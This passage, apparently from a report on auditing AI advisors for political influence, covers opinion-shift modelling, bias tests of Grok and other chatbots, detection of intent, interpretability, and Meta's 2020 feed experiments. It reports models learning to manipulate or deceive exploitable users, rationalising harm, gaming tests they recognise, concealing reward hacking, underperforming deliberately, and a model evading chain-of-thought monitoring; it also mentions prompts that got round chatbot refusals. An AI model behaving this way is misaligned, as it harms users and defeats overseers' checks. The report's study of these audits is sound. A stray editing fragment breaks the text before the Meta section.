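Here m is the share of the real opinion that remains after the edit. The AI's neutral point, ν, is the opinion it leaves unchanged. The effect is as if everyone had one more acquaintance, whose opinion is always ν.

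Suppose the average opinion of the congestion charge is 0.45, slightly against, and that m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7. If the AI edited everyone's posts once, the average post would be more favourable than its writer by:

one-off bias = (1 − m) × (ν − average opinion) = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Now let people read one another's posts, with a stubbornness of 0.3. The average opinion rises from 0.45 to 0.485, then to 0.505 and 0.516, and eventually settles at 0.53. For people who are all equally stubborn, in a network where everyone exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the final shift is:

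shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias = 0.7 ÷ 0.44 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08

The average has moved from slightly against the charge to slightly in favour. This shift is measured on the opinion scale, so it doesn't mean a gain of eight points in a poll. Its size depends heavily on stubbornness. If λ were 0.1, the same one-off bias would produce a shift of 0.16, and if λ were 0.6, the shift would be 0.03, smaller than the bias itself. An auditor would have to measure how stubborn people are about traffic before using the formula to make forecasts.

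The researchers then simulated the process on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, basing the AI's edits on how Gemma had edited posts in their audit. Across the settings they tried, the largest shift in average opinion on abortion was 8.9 times the one-off bias. It occurred when 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, starting opinions were almost evenly balanced, and the AI favoured the minority. By the simpler formula above, amplification that large would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less.

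These figures come from a simulation, and nobody has observed such a shift in a real population. The network was real, but the researchers generated the opinions and assumed how people would respond to one another. In the simulation, AI users accept every edit, and readers take every edited post as its author's sincere view. Real people can reject an edit or distrust a post that sounds like AI, and they hear news and opposing campaigns. In Kalla's experiment, weeks of covert argument by a chatbot hardly moved opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a working platform to measure the effects across a network.

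### One instruction to Grok

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts the AI model Grok to give background on a post. Grok adds its own claims instead of rewording the post, so an auditor can test its choice of facts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature using the instructions X had published. They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, all from different accounts, and had Grok explain each one five times, in three bullet points each time. GPT-5.4 classified the resulting 1,170 claims as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

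Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the stance and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38. Grok was also 4 points more likely to oppose pro-choice posts than pro-life ones.

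That comparison alone could mislead, because the two sets of posts may have differed in more than stance. If the pro-life posts made more factual claims, for example, Grok might have found more to support. The researchers therefore kept the posts the same and changed the instructions. X's template had four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and they removed one at a time. Only the third affected the bias. It asked Grok for "truthful and based insights" and told it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, while remaining objective. Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 28. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant, although a test with 78 posts could easily miss a difference of a few points.

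The guideline doesn't mention abortion or favour either side of any issue, so an inspector who read only the instructions might well have approved them. But the experiment is small, covering one topic with posts from 2016.

It also measures which side a claim helps, not whether the claim is true. One of the examples the researchers gave GPT-5.4 was a research finding that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month, which counted as support for abortion. Grok's measured bias would have been the same whether or not its claims were accurate.

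### What the companies measure

AI companies also run output audits on their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. For each of 100 topics, there are five versions with different political slants. On border policy, they range from a question about "racist border militarization" to one claiming that the country "is being invaded". The test looks for five faults:

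- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to score each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were least neutral when answering emotionally charged liberal questions.

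OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, most of which had nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased without contradicting the estimate. A grader that looks at one answer at a time may also miss a push so slight that it shows up only in the average of thousands of answers.

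Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses matched inputs more directly. It gives a model two requests on the same issue from opposite sides, such as essays in favour of each party's healthcare policy, and measures whether the answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

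| Model | Even-handedness score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Grok's high score seems inconsistent with its abortion bias and its Republican picks, but those results came from later versions of Grok and from different tasks. In Anthropic's test, a user openly asks for one side's case, whereas the other tests left Grok to choose what to bring up. Anthropic also tested Claude, Grok and Llama with the standing instructions their companies give them, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It warns that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

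To check the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 score some of the answers as well. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The scores therefore don't depend much on which of the two models does the grading, but the two could also agree because they share a leaning. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

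The companies' more recent reports contain less that can be compared. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in evaluations that included bias, and produced fewer failed or borderline answers in a new test of conversations about elections. The scores for named rivals are from November 2025, and OpenAI's are from October 2025. Both companies have since released several models.

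### Neutral by whose standard?

Every score above depends on somebody's idea of a neutral answer. Anthropic measures even-handedness by whether a model treats both sides equally. OpenAI designed its scoring using reference answers it wrote to follow its own guidelines, though even these do not score a perfect zero. Anthropic concedes that there is no consensus on how to define or measure political bias.

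As with the briefing for a deliberative poll, equal treatment can conflict with following the evidence. If the evidence favours the congestion charge, an accurate advisor would score lower on a test of equal treatment, and it could raise its score by padding the weaker case.

Another approach is to let users judge whether answers are neutral. Research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that people overwhelmingly perceive some popular models as leaning left. With a small change to the instructions, many models gave answers that seemed more neutral and that more users trusted. This approach has the advantage of taking the decision away from the company. But people judge neutrality relative to their own views. If an advisor has already moved the public towards the congestion charge, an answer that favours the charge may sound balanced to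 them, so a successful push could pass the audit.

Neutrality is easier to define for edits. When someone asks an advisor only to improve their wording, they have already said what they think, so the auditor can use their original text as the neutral point. No such baseline exists for facts and omissions, but the auditor can at least define neutrality before running the test and report whether the result holds under a different definition.

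### The tested system and the one people use

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies objected that researchers had not tested their chatbots the way the public uses them. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers on how to vote. Anthropic replied that key safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had put some of their questions through an API, the interface that lets programmers send requests to a model automatically. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar, NPR reports. OpenAI made the same complaint about Convovo's study, pointing out that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote.

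The objection is reasonable in principle, because a chatbot is more than a model. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists the election safeguards that companies add to their products. For example, ChatGPT provides live results from the Associated Press, and Claude displays a banner that sends people to an official-information service. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether these measures work. An API can also add text that the auditor doesn't want. According to UA.News, each of Convovo's requests to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could not see or remove.

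But a safeguard that stops a chatbot from naming a candidate doesn't remove the model's leaning. Parikh told reporters that simple prompts got round the refusals in the consumer apps, and that the candidates they then recommended largely matched his earlier results. NPR's reporters did something similar by saying they were in a hurry. An API test can therefore find a leaning in the model, but the auditor has to repeat the test in the product to find out how much of that leaning reaches users.

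The same product can also give different users different answers. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party when its memory was on. The CITP Blog reports a shift of 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democratic side for Democrats and 0.08 towards the Republican side for Republicans, although the Republican shift was not statistically clear on its own. Both shifts are small. They would nearly cancel out if an auditor averaged them, and an auditor using a fresh account would miss them entirely. The sources and tone hardly changed, and the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. For instance, with memory on, Democrats saw the Republican candidate named first in 48% of answers instead of 56%.

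This personalisation may increase as accounts get older. Before the election, ChatGPT told 41% of participants that their history included conversations about politics, elections or government. In the follow-up a week after the vote, the figure was 50%, according to CITP Blog.

Anthropic's even-handedness test also doesn't cover long conversations. It judges one answer to one short request, whereas Johnson talked to ChatGPT for hours and told it his principles, voting habits and views on refugees. Its later answers could draw on all of that information. An auditor can script long conversations between the advisor and simulated users, but no script will cover everything people say. Samples of real conversations that users agree to share would be a better guide.

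Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Paired requests that argue opposite sides of an issue in matching words don't look much like ordinary use, and neither does an order to name a candidate without hedging. Anthropic has published all its paired requests, so outsiders can check its results. But another developer could train a model on those requests, deliberately or by accident, and get a high score that doesn't carry over to other requests.

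An advisor may look even-handed in an audit because the model noticed the test or because its developer trained it on the published questions. The auditor can make this less likely by keeping some questions secret, asking them from ordinary accounts, and mixing them with requests for recipes and homework help. If the advisor is even-handed on the published questions but favors one side on the disguised ones, the published score is a poor guide to the answers users get. The answers alone won't show whether the model noticed the test or was trained on it.

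## Can anyone see whether the advisor intends to steer?

Two advisors can give the same slanted answers about the congestion charge for different reasons. One may have picked up the slant from its training text, while the other may slant its answers to raise support for the charge. Only the second, which acts for the sake of the outcome, intends to steer. To tell them apart, an auditor has to learn why each advisor answers as it does, which the answers alone rarely show.

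### Incentive and intent

Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguished an incentive, which training creates, from an intent, which the system may or may not acquire. Causal diagrams make both ideas more precise. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw arrows from each cause to its effects and look for a path from a system's decision to its reward. If the path passes through users' opinions, the system may have an incentive to change them. For example, a recommender's posts affect users' opinions, those opinions affect what they click, and designers reward the recommender for clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the recommender may earn more reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

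An auditor can look for such a path in a description of the training, without running the model. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) says the system needs both the ability to influence something and a motive to do so. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build their definition of intent on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, a system intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the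 insurer were certain to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Now suppose a company rewards its advisor each time Maria approves of an answer about the congestion charge, over ten conversations. In January, she approves of 60% of balanced answers and 50% of one-sided answers in favour of the charge. A single one-sided answer makes her a committed supporter, who approves of 90% of one-sided answers and still approves of 60% of balanced ones. The table shows the expected number of approvals.

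| Advisor's plan | Maria changes only if the advisor changes her | Maria becomes a supporter after the first conversation anyway | The Maria of January judges every answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced every time | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One-sided every time | 8.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Balanced once, then one-sided | 8.3 | 8.7 | 5.1 |

An advisor that considers only the next rating will give a balanced answer. One that plans for all ten ratings will be one-sided from the start, because it loses a little approval in the first conversation and gains much more later. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, this second advisor intends to change her mind, because it would do better to begin with a balanced answer if she were going to become a supporter anyway.

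Everitt and colleagues suggest removing this kind of incentive by rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions coming from a separate model of the user's original preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and deliberate influence can easily harm it. Political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective rewards a system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. In the last column of the table, the advisor gains nothing by changing Maria, so it stays balanced.

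But suppose the Maria of January approved of one-sided answers 70% of the time because they sounded confident. Even with her as the judge, the advisor would then expect 7 approvals for one-sided answers and 6 for balanced ones. It would give her one-sided answers, and she would become a committed supporter. The advisor would change her mind without having any incentive or intention to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless too. They tested their method on a simulated recommender, assuming that users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

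*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that a proxy can also bring back the incentive to steer. An advisor that isn't rewarded for changing Maria's view of the charge might still gain by persuading her to join a cycling group, which could have much the same effect on her view.

### What models learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit such incentives. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. An advisor like this would be more likely to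 harden people's existing opinions than to push everyone to one side.

In another setting, users used the model as a therapist. When only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour in them, while treating the others appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. An auditor who averaged its answers over all users would probably have missed the problem.

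The researchers simulated the users and made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how often a commercial advisor would learn manipulative behaviour. But a model can learn it even when only a few users are exploitable. The training optimised only one or two messages ahead, so the model could learn this behaviour without any reward for long-term planning.

### Changing the situation

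Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that an auditor can test from outside. The auditor guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the system intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

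For the congestion charge, the auditor could ask the advisor the same question twice, once as an undecided voter and once as someone who already supports the charge. If the advisor leaves out the cost to drivers only for the undecided voter, it may be trying to win support. If it leaves out the cost both times, the slant probably has another source.

However, the extra sentence may change more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate some French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. It is more likely that the extra sentence drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, as the test implies if taken literally. An advisor might likewise answer a committed supporter differently because it assumes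 they want different information. The auditor should therefore guarantee the outcome in several ways, for example by saying the city has already adopted the charge, and check whether the advisor responds consistently.

The test also assumes that the system behaves like an agent that adapts well to changes in its situation. Ward and colleagues show that, under strict conditions, their outside test agrees with their definition of intent, which is based on the system's own beliefs and goals. These conditions include the system always choosing the best available action, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet them.

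### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest place to look for intent. If an advisor wrote that Maria would support the charge as long as she didn't hear about the cost, an auditor would have strong evidence of steering.

Reassuring reasoning is much weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models reason before replying to simulated therapy patients. The reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful behaviour. It nearly always justified encouraging a user by appealing to that user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the facts, and it often supported deceiving people, supposedly for their own good. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning. They call the result motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already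 wants to do. They also warn that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so even openly manipulative reasoning doesn't prove intent.

The latest models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

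OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from those adversarial tests and that it saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a model can behave better while becoming harder to check. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same internal layers several times. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers feared that competitors would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

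### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, does not rely on what the model writes about itself. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have several ways to find out what those numbers represent.

| Method | What the auditor does | What a positive result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict something from the activations, such as whether the user supports the charge | The activations contain that information |
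| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a second network to break the activations down into features, many of which match a recognisable concept | Which concepts are active, including some the auditor had not thought of |
| Intervention | Strengthens, weakens or replaces part of the activations and compares the answers | That part affects what the model writes |

Researchers have used these methods to find political information. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites evidence that political perspective corresponds to roughly straight directions in a model's activations, so moving one way along a direction would mean moving from left to right politically. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) is about locating and steering such a partisan direction.

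*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) examines seven models in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of each prompt. Larger models leaned more towards the libertarian left, and prompts in English produced the strongest lean. The researchers could detect political leaning in the outputs of particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Changing those outputs shifted the models' answers in the intended direction, which shows that the heads affect political answers.

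Finding representations of political views inside a model does not show that the model intends to influence anyone. A model needs some representation of left and right to summarise both parties' manifestos fairly, and some idea of Maria's opinion to understand her question. An advisor with a strong internal lean may have learned it from its training text.

Evidence of intent would have to connect the advisor's answer to its expected effect. An auditor could look inside the model for its estimate of whether Maria will support the charge, then change that estimate so that the model treats her support as certain. If the one-sided answers stopped, but continued after unrelated changes of the same size, the advisor would probably have been giving them to win her support. This is Ward and colleagues' test applied inside the model, and it would work only if the auditor had found the right estimate.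 No one appears to have published such a test of a commercial advisor and public opinion.

### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers test auditing methods by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the model in that study pursued reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in ways its designers did not want, and further training taught it to conceal this. Marks and colleagues trained the model partly on documents that described the behaviour. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it.

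One technique from that work has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things the model has learned not to mention as an assistant. The teams' success shows that auditors can find a hidden objective. But the game involved only four teams and one model, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. In a different game, which Sheshadri and colleagues also cite, talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

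Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Several resemble opinion steering, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, being sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up, and trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents about the behaviour, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

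The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many different openings, which the tested model continued as plain text rather than answering as a chatbot. Tools for examining the models' internals helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the groups with the stronger training, they slightly lowered the agent's success rate on average.

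In one success, which is close to an audit of opinion, the agent investigated a version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using conversation alone, it found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI laws, and found the bias in 8 attempts. But it found the bias in 15 attempts with each of two tools that only prompted the model. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped, but the agent found the behaviour when a tool had the model write users' messages, because many of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

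The agent often saw a clue but still missed the behaviour behind it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Similarly, an auditor could see that features for traffic and fairness are active whenever the advisor discusses the congestion charge, but not realise that the advisor leaves out the cost to commuters.

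Another tool added a direction to the models' activations that was meant to make them more honest. It reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began to report faults they didn't have. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a model that had none. That false-positive rate matters to a regulator as much as the detection rate.

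Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses one in which a language model describes the activations and a second model tries to reconstruct them from the description. An auditing agent used this tool to find the root cause of the behaviour in Marks and colleagues' model without seeing the training data. Researchers have also used the tool to detect that a model has recognised a test, even when its output doesn't mention it. That could help an auditor decide whether a model that scores as even-handed on a test ordinarily behaves that way.

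However, the describing model can add inferences that go beyond the activations. The tool's developers therefore recommend looking for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses and checking them by other means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that activation oracles, related tools that answer questions about activations in plain language, have given auditing agents no clear gains in practice.

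All these games are probably easier than a real audit. The auditor knows there is something to find, and the researchers planted it by training the model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that developed during ordinary training may be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools in the same way, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. An auditor who found no intention to steer in a commercial advisor could therefore conclude little from that alone.

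### Whether intent matters

A slant from an advisor's training text affects people in the same way as deliberate steering, so an auditor can show that steering took place without determining whether it was intended. Good intentions don't make the influence harmless. The model in the therapy experiment justified encouraging people's worst impulses as good for them. An advisor could leave out the drawbacks of a congestion charge because it sincerely wanted to improve public health.

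The best argument for studying intent is that it helps predict what a system will do in untested situations. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One AI agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another trained on levels where the coin's position varied. On the original levels, both ran to the right and got the coin, so no number of tests on those levels would have revealed the difference between them. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the first agent ignored it and kept running to the end of the level, while the second went to the coin.

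Two advisors could have equal slants on a standard set of questions about the congestion charge but behave differently elsewhere. If the first advisor's slant comes from its training text, it will probably appear wherever that text was slanted, whoever is asking. If the second is trying to increase support for the charge, its slant may be stronger with undecided voters, grow before a referendum and spread to questions about asthma or tram fares. It may also disappear once the charge has become law. The standard questions would therefore be a fair measure of the first advisor's influence but a poor measure of the second's.

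But selective behaviour does not prove intent, because training alone can produce it, as may have happened with the model that singled out 2% of its users. When Williams and colleagues filtered lies about failed bookings out of another model's training, the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. That change could have come from a system that plans or from ordinary trial and error during training.

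For now, an advisor's incentives are a more practical guide for auditors than its intentions. If auditors know that training rewarded the advisor for approval, and that the advisor could change what people approved of, they know which users and topics to examine most closely, whether or not the advisor plans anything. Williams and colleagues suggest checking the model's answers to the kinds of users and questions it saw in training, because selective behaviour may not appear elsewhere. They note that only those who train the model can do this.

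## How far can an audit be trusted when the company controls access?

Anyone with an account can question the advisor, and no special access is needed to poll the public about the congestion charge. But for most of the stronger tests, an outside auditor needs something only the company can provide.

| What the auditor needs | What it is for | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure data: who used which version, when, and what it told them | Connecting changes of opinion with the advisor's answers | The auditor depends on what people remember |
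| The ability to randomise | Creating a control group among real users | The auditor has to estimate a baseline from old trends or other places |
| Notice of changes to the model and its instructions | Knowing which version had which effect | The advisor may change halfway through the study |
| The model's internals and training records | Finding incentives and testing for intent | The auditor sees only the answers |
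| Freedom to publish | Getting unwelcome results to the public | The published studies may be a favourable selection |

A company can grant most of this and still affect the result through what it declines to do, fails to mention or changes during the study. The best-documented example involves social media feeds, not chatbots.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

text's list of safeguards if used, so I kept separate sentences instead.
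</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Before the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let outside academics study how the two platforms affected political attitudes. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the group and chose its 15 other members. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, lists the safeguards in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. The academics took no money from Meta, and Meta had no authority to restrict their findings. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so nobody could quietly drop a test with an unwelcome result. Meta also planned to deposit the data, with identifying details removed, in a university archive where others could check the results.

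*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some consenting users were randomly given a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). But after three months, the groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a companion experiment, researchers cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

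Clegg took the results as further support for the view that little evidence shows key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation or meaningfully affect political attitudes. The experiments can't support a claim that broad. Iyer notes that three months may be too short, and that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared. The participants were also existing users, and the later experiment on X suggests that an algorithm's effects can persist after it is switched off. These results would all be compatible with Facebook having had a large effect on the country over ten years.

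### Sixty-three emergency changes

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed around the election. Meta called these "break-glass" measures and intended them to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the algorithm used as its control changed partway through, which Guess and colleagues had not reported.

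Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If untrustworthy sources supplied 10% of the chronological feed, for example, they would have supplied 5.9% of the algorithmic one. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic share by 24% and left the chronological share unchanged, the algorithmic share without those measures would have been 5.9 ÷ 0.76, or about 7.8%. The gap between the feeds would then have been 22% instead of 41%.

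This calculation probably overstates the correction, because the drop began nearly six weeks into a 13-week experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24% comes from comparing two periods, and the end of the campaign might have changed what news people shared even if Meta had done nothing. Bagchi and colleagues note that if false claims surged after the election, the 24% may instead understate how much the measures suppressed.

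Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They hold that the changes limit how far the findings generalise but do not invalidate them, and they had warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

The Facebook experiment is still valid, because random assignment made the groups alike, so it fairly compares a chronological feed with whatever Facebook was running during the study. But it measured the effect of replacing a temporary mixture of algorithms, including an emergency version, and readers took this for the effect of replacing Facebook's normal one. If the normal algorithm polarised people and the emergency version didn't, a comparison made largely under the emergency version could easily find no effect. The published results can't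 rule this out.

The public still doesn't know exactly what the comparison was. Meta gave a full list of the measures and their dates to the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but the committee did not publish it. A leaked memo that Jackson helped write describes only 12 of the 63 measures. One group of measures reduced a post's reach more when Facebook's software gave it a higher probability of containing hate speech or incitement. Meta withdrew these in early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored them after 6 January. Another measure demoted posts containing key phrases about voter fraud, and Meta withdrew it on 30 November.

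Meta may have acted in good faith, since it had good reasons to act during a disputed election. But Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms, unlike academics running experiments, do not register changes to their algorithms in advance. A company that knew about a study could improve its image by changing its system only while the study ran.

The same could happen to an audit of the advisor. Suppose the auditor starts a three-month trial in September, with a referendum on the congestion charge due in November. In October, the company instructs the advisor to give the costs and benefits equal space whenever anyone mentions the referendum, and in January it removes the instruction. The auditor finds no effect on opinion and publishes the result in spring, when the advisor no longer has the instruction that was in place for much of the trial. With a dated log of changes, the auditor would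 have known which weeks to analyse separately, though the log would not have prevented the changes.

### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's own observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews with Meta's staff and the outside academics, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In *Independence by Permission*, published in Science in 2023, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think the project should be a model for others, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

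Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics controlled the design, the interpretation and the text. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test, such as a feed designed to reduce polarisation. They could therefore study the effects of removing something from Facebook, but not whether a better Facebook was possible. Because they were not Meta employees, they could not hold the raw data on individual users, so they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

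Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this description, the lead researchers on a paper wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta did not provide it. After Science had accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned regretting this, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. Another team on the project was already working with some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. The difference hardly matters to an auditor, because the analysis wasn't done in either case.

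Although the academics were free to publish everything eventually, Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platforms, which they had told Wagner they expected to show the smallest effects. They had good reasons, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame, while a broader study of how information travels on the platform came later.

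Researchers still disagree about how much Meta's tools affected the findings. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another study from the project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues used Meta's internal classifiers to predict users' ideology when choosing whom to invite. Another classifier marked posts as political or social. In English, 83% of the posts it marked were political or social, and it caught 82% of all such posts. The paper discloses that Meta also wrote the code that prepared the raw data, and that the outside researchers reviewed and approved that code.

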